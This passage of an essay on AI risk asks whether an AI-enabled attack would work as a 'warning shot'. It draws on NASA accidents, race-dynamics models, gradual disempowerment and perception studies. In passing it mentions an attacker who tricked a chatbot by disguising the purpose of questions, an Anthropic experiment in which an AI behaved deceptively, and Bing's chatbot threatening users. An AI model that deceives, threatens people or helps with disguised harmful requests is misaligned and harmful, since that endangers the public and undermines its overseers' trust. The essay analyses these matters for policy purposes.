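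Meanwhile, foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and striking the shuttle, and engineers had come to accept this too. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged the wing of *Columbia*, which broke up on re-entry, killing another seven people. A few days later the programme manager held up a similar piece at a press conference, doubted that it could have caused the accident, and said, "We were comfortable with it." Vaughan, who worked on the investigation, found nearly the same organisational causes as in the accident 17 years earlier.

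An AI-enabled attack could follow that course, causing a real break and prompting real reforms that budget cuts and years without another attack then erode. Someone who looked at the law a year after the attack would say that society had treated it as decisive, but someone who looked fifteen years later might say the opposite. The comparison is weakened by the fact that a public is not an engineering organisation, and nobody inspects society after each attack as NASA inspected its boosters. Psychologists have directly tested whether ordinary people lose track of slow change.

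### An attack as a reason to build more

A society can also react strongly but, from the sceptics' point of view, in the wrong direction. The Soviet Union's launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 frightened the American public, although one American admiral dismissed it as a hunk of iron. Americans had seen what a rocket could do, and they wanted better ones. Within a year Congress had passed a law that put large sums into scientific education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled.

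AI companies could make a similar case after an attack. Besides the call for pandemic-defence AI, the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a subtler argument that a company could make if the attacker had tricked its chatbot into helping by disguising the purpose of the questions. The company could say that the trick worked only because the model was not capable enough to detect it, and that the solution was a more capable model.

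*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a mathematical reason to expect such a response. In a simplified version of its model, two companies race to build a very powerful system. Let *p* be the chance that the system turns out safe, *W* the prize for the winner, *S* the much smaller share left for the loser, and *D* the harm a disaster would do to each company. The winner can expect *pW* − (1 − *p*)*D*, and the loser *pS* − (1 − *p*)*D*. The advantage of winning is the difference, *p*(*W* − *S*), which does not depend on *D*. A warning shot may therefore convince both companies that *D* is far larger than they had thought without giving either less reason to race.

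The result is worse if each company thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. If *p*₁ is the chance that a company's own system is safe and *p*₂ is the chance that its rival's is, the advantage of winning is *p*₁*W* − *p*₂*S* + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)*D*, which grows with *D* when *p*₁ is greater than *p*₂. A company that has just learned to fear a catastrophe, and thinks it is more careful than its rival, therefore has more reason to speed up.

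This argument assumes that the disaster harms the winner and loser equally, which is fair for a catastrophe that kills everyone but doubtful for misuse. If the station attackers had used a company's hosted chatbot, the victims' relatives would sue that company and customers might leave it, while its competitors lost nothing. *D* would not cancel, so the company would have a selfish reason to be careful. However, the attackers used a downloaded model, whose developer might be in another country and might not know who they were.

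Redirection can also work against the companies. The United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by toppling the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, if enough of them already wanted a ban. Such politicians would be policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense. The companies currently have the advantage because they can offer a defensive product on the day of an attack, whereas a treaty takes years.

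### Who can be surprised?

The "unexpected" test rests on the principle that an event should change someone's mind only if they considered it more likely under one theory than another. Suppose an official thinks AI is equally likely to be manageable or out of control, and puts the chance of an attack like the one on the station at 90 per cent in either case. When the attack happens, she learns nothing about which is true. Suppose instead that she had put the chance at 30 per cent if AI was manageable and 90 per cent if it was out of control. After the attack, she should think AI is three times as likely to be out of control as manageable.

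The more often experts predict an AI-enabled attack, the easier it is for people to say, when one happens, that everybody knew it was coming.

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, and she was tired of hearing allies say that they could only hope for a warning shot. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she argues that an event works as a warning only for people who already understand the danger. They must know beforehand that such an event would confirm the danger, recognise the event quickly when it comes, and see what to do next.

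Elmore imagines an AI that controls equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients after deciding that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. The news arrives one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. When investigators eventually find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, some people do not believe it, and others start debating whether such patients should have been kept alive at all. The next time something similar happens, people worry less because they have heard it before. Elmore thinks that disasters produce confusion, misattribution and normalisation by default.

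MIRI wants the audience to be surprised and Elmore wants it to be prepared. They can both be right, because an event has most effect on people who know what it would mean but did not expect it, or did not expect it so soon. Elmore says she was in that position when she first saw ChatGPT hold a conversation. She had studied how hard human language was supposed to be for a machine, and within months she left her job to start PauseAI US. Campaigners who expected a disaster all along do not need persuading, and people who have never thought about AI risk may see only a gas attack, so the group most affected could be quite small.

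Elmore's other examples are weaker. She writes that AI safety researchers had agreed to treat deceptive behaviour by an AI as a reason to shut everything down, but when an Anthropic experiment produced such behaviour, they argued over whether it counted. In a reply to Elmore, Stefan Torges doubted that a research paper could be a shock in the political sense. He thought ChatGPT was one, and it set off a flurry of policymaking, little of which lasted.

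Another reply quotes the writer Gwern, who sees a warning shot as a conclusion people draw, not a fact they observe. After a near miss, one person says it was close and another says nothing happened. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, calling itself Sydney, threatened users in 2023, people treated it as a joke.

*The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that a chatbot was sentient. The effect is that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and the alarm is then hard to raise again once the technology has caught up. Nobody died in either of these incidents, so they are poor evidence of how people would react to sixty deaths, but they may be better evidence of how the public would treat the experts who tried to explain those deaths.

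The argument about preparation also leaves out that a disaster can prompt a government to act even when it teaches the government nothing new. A town may pay for flood defences only after the flood that its engineers predicted. Elmore herself lists this among the attractions of warning shots, because many people already distrust the AI industry but have other priorities, and a disaster would make the issue more pressing to them.

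### A lower bar, and a slower route

MIRI insists that a catastrophe must provoke hostility to AI development itself because it wants governments to halt the race towards superintelligence. Rules against misuse need much less. The aviation security rules that followed September 11, for example, did not require anyone to turn against aircraft. If the aim is to make laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA, or to make AI companies report suspicious users, the backlash test is unnecessary, and an AI-assisted pandemic or a cyberattack on a water system looks considerably more likely to bring about the desired rules.

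That answers MIRI's pessimism about misuse rules but not some of the sceptics' case, because attribution matters even at the lower bar. Without hostility to AI, legislators can respond to the station attack by restricting chemicals and putting more police on platforms while leaving chatbots alone. Policy would have changed, perhaps sensibly, but the attack would still be one more step as far as AI was concerned.

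The machine-learning researcher David Krueger questions whether a catastrophe is needed to raise concern about AI. In *Warning shots*, which counts the Hugging Face incident as a warning shot, he writes that this concern has grown steadily over the more than 15 years he has followed it, and very fast since the start of 2026. He thinks most people are inattentive or confused about AI risk rather than indifferent to it, and that lesser incidents and public statements can correct this, as could job losses.

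Events in 2026 support his view to some extent. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders, jointly asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development (Fortune, 2026). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic then went viral. Geoffrey Hinton, a far more famous scientist, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, but his departure had less effect, according to Fortune. If early alarms always made later ones harder to raise, Hinton's should have weakened Coxon's. Even MIRI wrote in autumn 2026 that the global conversation on AI had begun.

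Discussing a risk is still some way short of passing a law, but Krueger expects more than discussion because AI differs from the usual precedents. He argues that politicians could wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before acting because their own lives were not at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one.

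They did, and their first response was to build them. The comparison also fits superintelligence better than misuse. A gas attack on commuters threatens very few legislators personally, so they could still wait to act on an event of that kind. An engineered pandemic would be different, because cabinet members could catch it.

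## The view that the worst harm may never arrive as a single event

Some researchers think the worst harm from AI could build up over years, through losses that each look bearable. People who expect a catastrophe to change society decisively and people who expect society to carry on much as before both assume a single event. If these researchers are right, a government that waits for a disaster before making reforms may never make them.

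### Two routes to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguished between decisive and accumulative risks, a distinction that later writers on slow AI risk have built on or attacked. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a decline from which humanity could not recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, AI would cause such an outcome through an abrupt, large-scale event. The usual example is a superintelligent machine that is told to make paperclips and seizes the world's resources to do so. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

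She explains the accumulative route with systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. The route begins with many AI systems, each causing trouble in one area, such as a labour market or an election. The trouble spreads along particular connections, whereas a superintelligence would reach everywhere at once. Disruptions from different sources then worsen one another. Society also becomes less able to correct itself, so each new shock is more likely to deepen existing problems. Eventually society collapses under a shock it would once have absorbed.

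In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Faked videos and tailored propaganda are so common that rational public debate has become almost impossible. Criminals control networks of hijacked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, governments busy with emergencies at home cannot organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society with steady markets and trusted news would presumably have recovered from the same blackout after a few terrible weeks.

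The scenario describes how a collapse could happen, but Kasirzadeh does not estimate how likely it is. She concludes only that there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, which will not persuade anyone who finds both far-fetched. She also answers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She argues that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. But COVID-19 only partly supports her argument, because civilisation survived even though the pandemic disrupted economies almost everywhere.

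Kasirzadeh's advice on governance depends less on the worst case, and she recommends preparing for both kinds of catastrophe. For a decisive one, she proposes central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans. For an accumulative one, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She argues that some specialists now study privacy and disinformation while others study extinction, so dangers that fall between the two fields can grow unnoticed. The main difficulty is telling when accumulated damage has become critical, a question she leaves open. Regulators can measure a bank's capital, but nobody has an equivalent measure of public trust.

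### Losing influence without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a route to catastrophic harm that involves no attack or triggering event. David Krueger, one of its co-authors, doubts that public concern about AI depends on a catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without them. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to treat them tolerably. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work, generated most of the tax revenue and replaced people in the security forces, every state could end up in that position.

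This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and armies and ministries face similar pressure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests an early stage in which people working alone compete with people assisted by AI. The assisted teams might win because they are more efficient, even if the values expressed in their work had drifted away from those of people working alone.

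The loss could be hard to notice because much else might be improving. In the milder version, incomes rise and crime falls while people lose influence over the economy and the state. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, but no single day would mark the change.

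They contrast this process with deliberate misuse. Misuse could still contribute to it if a government responded to an attack like the one on the railway station by buying AI systems to watch its population. CSIS warns that, in the long run, governments that misuse AI while fighting terrorism may pose one of the gravest dangers, because surveillance built for security can turn into political control. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state able to predict and prevent unrest has removed one of the oldest checks on its power. The attack would then be a decisive event in terms of public attention and policy change, while the response to it would have hastened a slower loss of checks on state power that attracted much less notice.

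### Threats that creep

Researchers who study how governments handle emergencies call this kind of danger a creeping crisis. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define it as a threat to important values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and in different places. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it comes and goes, and the authorities never deal with it adequately.

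Their examples include AIDS, which American politicians avoided discussing for years while it killed gay men, drug users and minorities. The Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. In the Netherlands, experts had long warned about drug gangs' violence and money. In September 2019 an assassin killed Derk Wiersum, a lawyer representing a witness against a gang leader, outside his home in Amsterdam. The next day, politicians professed shock and called for a broad campaign against organised crime.

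A burst of attention may even help such a threat persist. Officials fix one symptom, the public relaxes, and the cause keeps growing. Nobody is clearly responsible for the problem, since it is neither a routine risk nor an emergency, and a politician who declares a crisis invites questions about why nobody acted sooner. Boin and colleagues also think a society can recognise a threat and decide to live with it because people depend on whatever produces it, as they do on cheap antibiotics. Chatbots fit this description well, because people depend on them too.

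The Southport Inquiry compiled a list of more than thirty attacks in several countries. These are also the sort of smaller events that Boin and colleagues have in mind, and the inquiry itself is an example of a burst of attention. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, anger focused on OpenAI's failure to call the police, a fault the company could correct without anyone asking what the other cases had in common.

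However, the concept is rather loose. The case studies in *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, which the same three researchers edited, range from antimicrobial resistance to energy extraction and big data. The definition also includes only threats that are inadequately addressed, so the examples cannot show that governments usually neglect slow threats. Governments did act to protect the ozone layer, although only after more than a decade, when scientists had discovered a hole in it.

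### Terrorists who get slightly better

The view seems much less strange when applied to misuse. CSIS describes terrorist groups as conservative, since a bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money and can expose the people who built it. Guns and a few kinds of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade. CSIS therefore expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, and to help terrorists at least as much with propaganda, recruitment and fraud. The record so far mostly fits that expectation. AI has made it quicker to research a target or translate a video, but there is still little sign of a change in the kind of attack terrorists can carry out.

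A modest increase in attackers' success rate can still kill many people. Suppose a country faces 100 plots a year, of which 10 succeed, and AI raises the number that succeed to 13. Over ten years, there would be 30 more successful attacks. Each would look like an ordinary stabbing or bombing, and no investigator could say which 30 would otherwise have failed. The public would be reacting to 130 separate attacks rather than to a single AI-enabled catastrophe.

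Company safety checks can miss the same kind of pattern. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a long history of use, because assessments focus on vivid catastrophes and single answers. They are concerned with flattery, manipulation and the loss of privacy, and they stress that repeated use can also do people good. But the exchanges on the station attackers' laptop would pose a similar problem, because they covered four months and many of the questions, each read on its own, could have come from a chemistry student.

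CSIS and Kasirzadeh both expect many small harms, but CSIS considers the danger moderate, while Kasirzadeh thinks people underrate it. CSIS measures how much attackers gain from the technology, minus what the police gain from it, while Kasirzadeh looks at what society loses from each harm and whether it recovers. If a country recovers fully after every attack, 30 additional attacks do roughly 30 times the harm of one. But if each attack leaves hospitals, police or public trust a little weaker, the thirtieth could do far more damage than the first with the same weapon.

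Neither offers evidence on this point, but researchers should be able to collect some, for example by measuring how long hospitals take to restore services after successive cyberattacks. Lengthening recovery times would support Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, and stable ones would count against it. Without such measurements, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a society that has not collapsed may not have met its trigger yet.

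CSIS does not rule out a catastrophe either. It notes that most terrorist groups would not want to infect their own supporters with a disease, and it worries more about cults and nihilists who want mass death for its own sake. Gradual progress in methods can also have a sudden effect on the public. The September 11 attackers combined two well-established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism, but few people experienced the attacks as an incremental change.

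### What people would blame

Kasirzadeh's account is awkward for the view that the worst harm will not be an event, because its trigger is an enormous event. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents would be sudden, rare and harmful, and everybody affected would learn of it when they lost power. On the day, nobody could distinguish it from a decisive catastrophe. Only Kulveit and colleagues describe a harm that occurs without any event.

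The public might therefore blame the trigger and overlook the build-up. Suppose that before the station attack, criminals using AI had disabled the city's ambulance dispatch system, and months of faked emergency alerts had taught commuters to ignore real ones. The attack kills sixty people, when it might otherwise have killed twenty. At first, everyone would see only a gas attack. An inquiry might later attribute forty of the deaths to the earlier damage, but by then legislators would probably have passed laws on chemicals and chatbots.

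Boin and colleagues expect this kind of mistake, arguing that people tend to take the visible outbreak for the whole problem and that officials favour ready-made remedies for its short-term effects. Their Dutch example is more encouraging, since politicians responded to one murder by talking about organised crime in general. The financial crisis of 2007–08 is a stronger exception, because the new rules on bank capital dealt with weaknesses that had built up before any bank failed. In both cases, specialists already understood the underlying problem and could explain it when people were ready to listen. Specialists could do the same for AI only if someone had recorded the smaller harms before the triggering event.

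### Whether a slow catastrophe leaves time to stop it

One objection is that slow dangers give people time to correct course. If a superintelligence seized power overnight, people would have no second chance, whereas a decline over twenty years leaves time for elections, lawsuits, strikes and new laws.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops the most detailed recent version of this objection. He complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would restrain it. In their scenarios, societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, which he finds implausible given how people have fought over earlier technologies. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI is about to take over could provoke mass resistance long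 before any takeover.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries during the decline, and Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They argue that people's means of resistance would be weakening at the same time. Strikes are less effective when employers can do without workers, and companies enriched by AI can use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. Remedies can also backfire. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, for example, they rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

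Boin and colleagues call time a "precious commodity" in a creeping crisis, but warn that it makes no difference if the authorities do not realise it is running out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry about armed forces, where small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders had already given up their authority. People who compare each year with the one before could miss such a change altogether.

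These replies work better for gradual disempowerment than for misuse. Thirty more bombings would not stop a parliament from legislating or a court from hearing a case, and each would leave victims, suspects and a police file. If someone was comparing those files, the country would have the time and means to respond.

Jedlička forecasts that the expectation of extremely powerful AI may cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology itself causes a break. In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on controlling the pace of development, although they had no mass-casualty attack to point to. This fits his forecast better than it fits the view that society will drift without opposition. But a letter is a mild form of resistance, and Jedlička has in mind conflict serious enough to change the course of the technology.

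## Whether people notice gradual change

Sceptics who expect society to absorb an AI-enabled attack and researchers who fear that harm will build up unnoticed both assume that people lose track of a change if it comes slowly enough. The usual illustration, a frog that stays in slowly heated water, is folklore, and real frogs try to get out. Studies of people offer better evidence, although they dealt with winter weather, jars of pennies and coloured dots rather than AI.

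### The lake at Townsville

Princeton, New Jersey, has had no dramatic floods, fires or droughts to show its residents that the climate is changing. But Grace Liu, then a student there, learned that the local lake had not frozen over for several years in a row and that people missed skating on it. In *Informing the Boiling Frog*, Liu and her co-researchers explain that they began to wonder whether a yes-or-no fact like this might make people notice climate change when a slowly rising temperature did not.

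For *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues recruited 799 Americans online and told them about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. One group saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers made the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends, and the underlying change was gradual in both. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10.

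Among the 766 people left after exclusions, the lake group gave an average rating of 7.5 and the temperature group 6.6. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports an effect of *d* = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), meaning that the averages were 0.4 standard deviations apart. If you picked one person at random from each group, the person from the lake group would give the higher rating about 61 times in 100. The lake group also thought that the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. The result held in a repeat with 440 people, and in a version with 301 people in which the temperature graph included a trend line.

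The effect is real but modest, and the temperature group's score matters as much as the gap between the groups. People who saw only a gradual rise still rated its impact at 6.6 out of 10, which suggests they noticed it. However, they saw 80 years of data at once, which people don't see when they experience a mild winter day.

In a second experiment, 398 recruits said whether they had seen a "changepoint", a point at which the pattern clearly shifted. Neither kind of graph contained one, but 73 per cent of the lake group reported one, compared with 56 per cent of the temperature group. The lake group also agreed more closely on the year of the supposed shift. In both groups, people who thought they had seen a sudden shift rated the impact of climate change higher.

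### Ten winters

To see how the illusion arises, suppose a lake freezes in any winter that averages 29°F (about −2°C) or below.

| Winter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (°F) | 26 | 28 | 27 | 29 | 28 | 30 | 29 | 31 | 30 | 32 |
| Frozen? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The temperature repeatedly goes up two degrees and then down one, so no single winter stands out as the point when the climate changed. The bottom row looks quite different because the lake froze in each of the first five winters but in only one of the last five. The temperature pattern didn't change after the fifth winter, but anyone who had lived beside the lake would probably say that something happened then.

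Liu and colleagues explain this with a model of an ideal observer who uses Bayes' rule to work out when a break occurred:

P(break after winter *i* | data) ∝ P(data | break after winter *i*) × P(break after winter *i*)

For the lake, the observer assumes one probability of freezing before the break and another after it. For the temperatures, the observer assumes one average before and another after, with the same amount of random variation around each.

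An observer can estimate when a break occurred in the ten winters by treating every possible date as equally likely at the start and using the best-fitting figures on each side of it. Based on the freezing record, the probability of a break is 42 per cent after the fifth winter and 29 per cent after the seventh. Based on the temperature record, the most likely date has a probability of only 25 per cent, with the rest spread over eight others, if the observer counts the whole spread of temperatures as ordinary variation. The observer can take a mild winter for a fluctuation around a cold average, but a lake that fails to freeze looks like evidence that the odds have changed.

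The result depends on how much noise the observer expects. If the assumed variance of the ten temperatures falls from 3 to 1, the probability of the best date rises from 25 to 55 per cent. Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern in their simulations when they set the model's assumed variation too low. So people who know a subject well enough to tell noise from signal might also see a break in a smooth series.

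The model can only estimate the date of a single break, not whether the change was gradual. It therefore better explains why people agree on a date than why they see a break in the first place.

A third experiment, with 247 people, used five real lakes instead of Townsville, and the gap persisted (7.76 versus 6.71). These lakes had the strongest trends in a global database, so data from a typical lake might make less of an impression. People may also have feelings about skating that they don't have about temperature readings. In another test with 200 people, the researchers relabelled the same yes-or-no data "Above 29°F" and "Below 29°F". The temperature labels made a difference when the trend was faint but not when it was clear.

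### How long unusual weather stays unusual

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied people's reactions to each year's weather outside a laboratory, using 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of tweets about the weather with the temperature and with the usual temperature at that time of year in the 1980s.

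People talked more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but only while it was new. After a county had more than five unusually cold years in a row, the cold no longer drew extra comment. Interest in unusual heat seemed to fade even faster, though the estimates for heat were less precise. Moore and colleagues inferred from this pattern that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four.

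This is a shifting baseline, a standard of what is normal that changes with recent experience. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly made the idea well known in a 1995 article, which argued that each generation of researchers took as normal the fish stocks it found at the start of its career. The tweets suggest that a baseline can shift in much less than a generation.

A slow trend can be hard to notice when people compare the present only with recent years. If a place warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare today with about five years ago, the difference they see is always about 0.25°C, however hot the place becomes. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of the baseline people use to climate projections for a future with high emissions. In those projections, the United States grows far hotter over the century, but about a quarter of the simulated years would still seem cooler than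 normal.

People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying heaters or warmer coats. To check, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made people's language more negative, and the effect had not faded after five to ten years of exposure. People had stopped remarking on the temperatures even though they still worsened their mood. If the same happens with AI-assisted crime, a drop in press coverage will be poor evidence that people have learned to cope with it.

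Fast change is much harder to miss than slow change when people compare the present with a few years earlier. Someone who judged AI in December 2026 against what it could do two to eight years before would see an enormous difference, because most of that period predates ChatGPT. But nobody has measured the baseline people use for technology, and it could be only months old. A person who uses a chatbot every day may well compare it with the previous version.

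Moore and colleagues also limit their finding to average temperatures. They suspect that people are less likely to come to see storms, fires and floods as normal, because these are more noticeable and do more harm. The study is therefore a better guide to how people would treat the thirty-odd cases before the Southport Inquiry than sixty deaths in a railway station in one morning.

### The penny jars

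An experiment on cheating once looked like ideal evidence that people tolerate wrongdoing if it grows by small steps. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to approve or reject other people's estimates of the money in jars that each held about $10. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds before they jumped to about $14. For the other group, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. Approving a high estimate paid more, but carried the risk of a $5 fine if a random check exposed it. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw identical estimates, the group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52 per cent and the other group approved 24 per cent.

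The finding has not replicated. Max Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication that did not confirm the results, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He was writing on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers who published with Francesca Gino report who handled the data. He said Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four of the paper's studies and that he had never had the raw data. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* page in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists one attempt, which failed. The paper should not be used as evidence in an argument about AI. Vaughan's account of how NASA came to accept damaged seals is unaffected because it is based on the agency's archives.

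A related finding has held up better. According to FORRT's *Misinformation and Morality* entry, Effron and Raj found in 2019 that people considered it less unethical to publish and share a fake-news headline if they had already encountered it, and a separate team found the same effect in 2025. This effect of repetition suggests that the tenth stabbing planned with a chatbot might provoke less outrage than the first, but it gives no reason to think that ten stabbings would make the public more willing to accept something worse, such as a gas attack.

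Small steps may also change people's own behavior. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at twice the rate of other participants when their opportunities to cheat started small and gradually grew. This finding is more relevant to a company loosening its own safety rules than to a public watching the news.

### When blue dots become common

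People can also lose track of change because the meaning of a word drifts. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 per cent to 6 per cent. As blue dots became rare, these students began to count as blue purplish dots that they had earlier rejected.

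People widened a category as examples of it became rarer, even when they were warned, asked to be consistent, or offered $10 for being the most consistent. The same happened with more serious judgements. In a study of 48 students, the half who saw threatening faces become rare began to see neutral faces as threatening. In a group of 84, students who saw fewer unethical research proposals began to reject ambiguous ones.

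AI-assisted attacks have been getting more common, so the reverse case, tested in the fifth study, is more relevant. As the share of blue dots rose from 6 to 50 per cent, students became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. People's idea of an AI-enabled attack could narrow in the same way. When such attacks were rare, any sign of chatbot use in a suspect's search history might have been enough for people to apply the label. Once chatbot use appears in most case files, they may apply it only when the AI did something remarkable, and a count of "AI attacks" based on their judgement would then understate the increase.

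One small study is weak support for this conclusion. Its final sample was 22 students split between two conditions, and none of them judged faces, research proposals or crimes. Research on visual search has found something close to the opposite. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people looking for a target tend to miss it more often when it is rare, because they become more cautious about saying they have found one. If that pattern applied here, police officers would get better at recognising AI's role as cases became more common. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people are searching for cases or sorting those already in front of them.

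Two details of the dot experiments count against applying them to a catastrophe. First, the shift in judgement mainly affected dots in the middle of the range, and people still called very blue dots blue. A poison gas attack planned with four months of help from a chatbot is a similarly clear case. Second, a sudden drop in the number of blue dots changed people's judgements roughly as much as a gradual one. The experiments show that people judge cases by comparison with other recent cases, not that they fail to notice slow change.

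### What carries over to AI

Nobody appears to have run the obvious experiment of showing one group AI's progress as a rising curve and another group the same progress as a yearly list of what AI could and could not do, but there are some similar experiments.

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions* (2025) comes closest to testing whether people notice gradual change. In this longitudinal study, philosophers rated answers to philosophical questions each year without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI's average score rose from 2.85 in 2023 to 3.75 in 2024, while human experts scored 3.45 and 3.82. The AI eventually outscored the experts even on originality. The philosophers recognised better answers, but over the same period their stated attitudes to the AI became more sceptical, perhaps partly because experience had taught them more about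 its faults.

*Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) suggests that people may also miss gradual change because they predict whether an AI will succeed at a task largely from how hard the task would be for a human. Someone who has watched a chatbot fail at a simple puzzle may assume it could not help with advanced chemistry, and overlook real progress there.

AI's progress seems gradual in at least one large field, text-based workplace tasks. According to MIT Sloan, researchers at MIT FutureTech collected more than 60,000 workers' evaluations of AI responses to over 6,000 such tasks, and found that ability had risen broadly across tasks instead of surging on a few. But people do not necessarily experience progress as gradual. *the twilight of the chatbots*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, argues that they feel a steady doubling of capability as a series of shocks, because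 AI is not a serious cybersecurity threat "until suddenly it is".

This seems similar to the lake example. A person with a job to do wants to know whether AI can do it, and the answer is no for years and then yes. Changes in AI may therefore be easier to notice than changes in the climate, because everyday use already turns gradual improvement into a yes-or-no record. Dangerous abilities are an exception. Few people ever ask a chatbot to design a pathogen, so most would not know that the answer had changed unless someone told them.

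Surprise is also likely because people are bad at predicting compounding growth. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) gave people several weeks of real COVID-19 case numbers and asked them to predict later ones. The predictions were too low, though showing people the raw numbers instead of a graph reduced the error. Suppose an ability doubles every four months, and an official who sees it go from 1 to 2 expects it to keep rising by 1 every four months. After two years the official expects 7, but the true figure is 64. The official would be too relaxed beforehand and badly startled afterwards, which is roughly the state of mind in which MIRI thinks a warning shot works best.

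People may notice a change without wanting to do anything about it. The people who rated Townsville were paid 40 cents for a task that took about two minutes, and Liu and colleagues leave to future research whether noticing a change leads people to act. In an experiment reported by ScienceBlog, participants read that experts expected machines to replace workers in a wide range of professions, from software engineers to nurses. Even those who read that human-level AI could arrive within a few years barely changed their expectations about jobs or their demands for new policies. This gives some reason to doubt that noticing leads to action, although the participants had read a forecast and had not lived through an attack.

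## Whether the number of deaths decides how strongly people react

People who are unmoved by a forecast may still react to an attack. The number of deaths is a poor guide to how a society will respond, although a threshold like the fifty deaths or serious injuries that Casper and colleagues use is easy to apply.

### One accident or a hundred

To compare dangers, analysts once proposed a formula in which the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people is *N* to the power α. One hundred accidents that kill one person each always have a total social cost of 100, because 1 to any power is 1. The social cost of a single accident that kills 100 people depends on α.

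| Exponent α | One accident killing 100 | 100 accidents killing one each | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | Each further death in the same accident adds less than the one before |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Every death counts the same, however the deaths are grouped |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 100 | Each further death in the same accident adds more than the one before |

How the station attack compares with the Southport Inquiry's list depends on the exponent. If the seventy deaths on that list had been spread evenly over thirty cases, the sixty deaths at the station would count more than four times as much as the whole list with an exponent of 1.5, and about a sixth as much with an exponent of 0.5.

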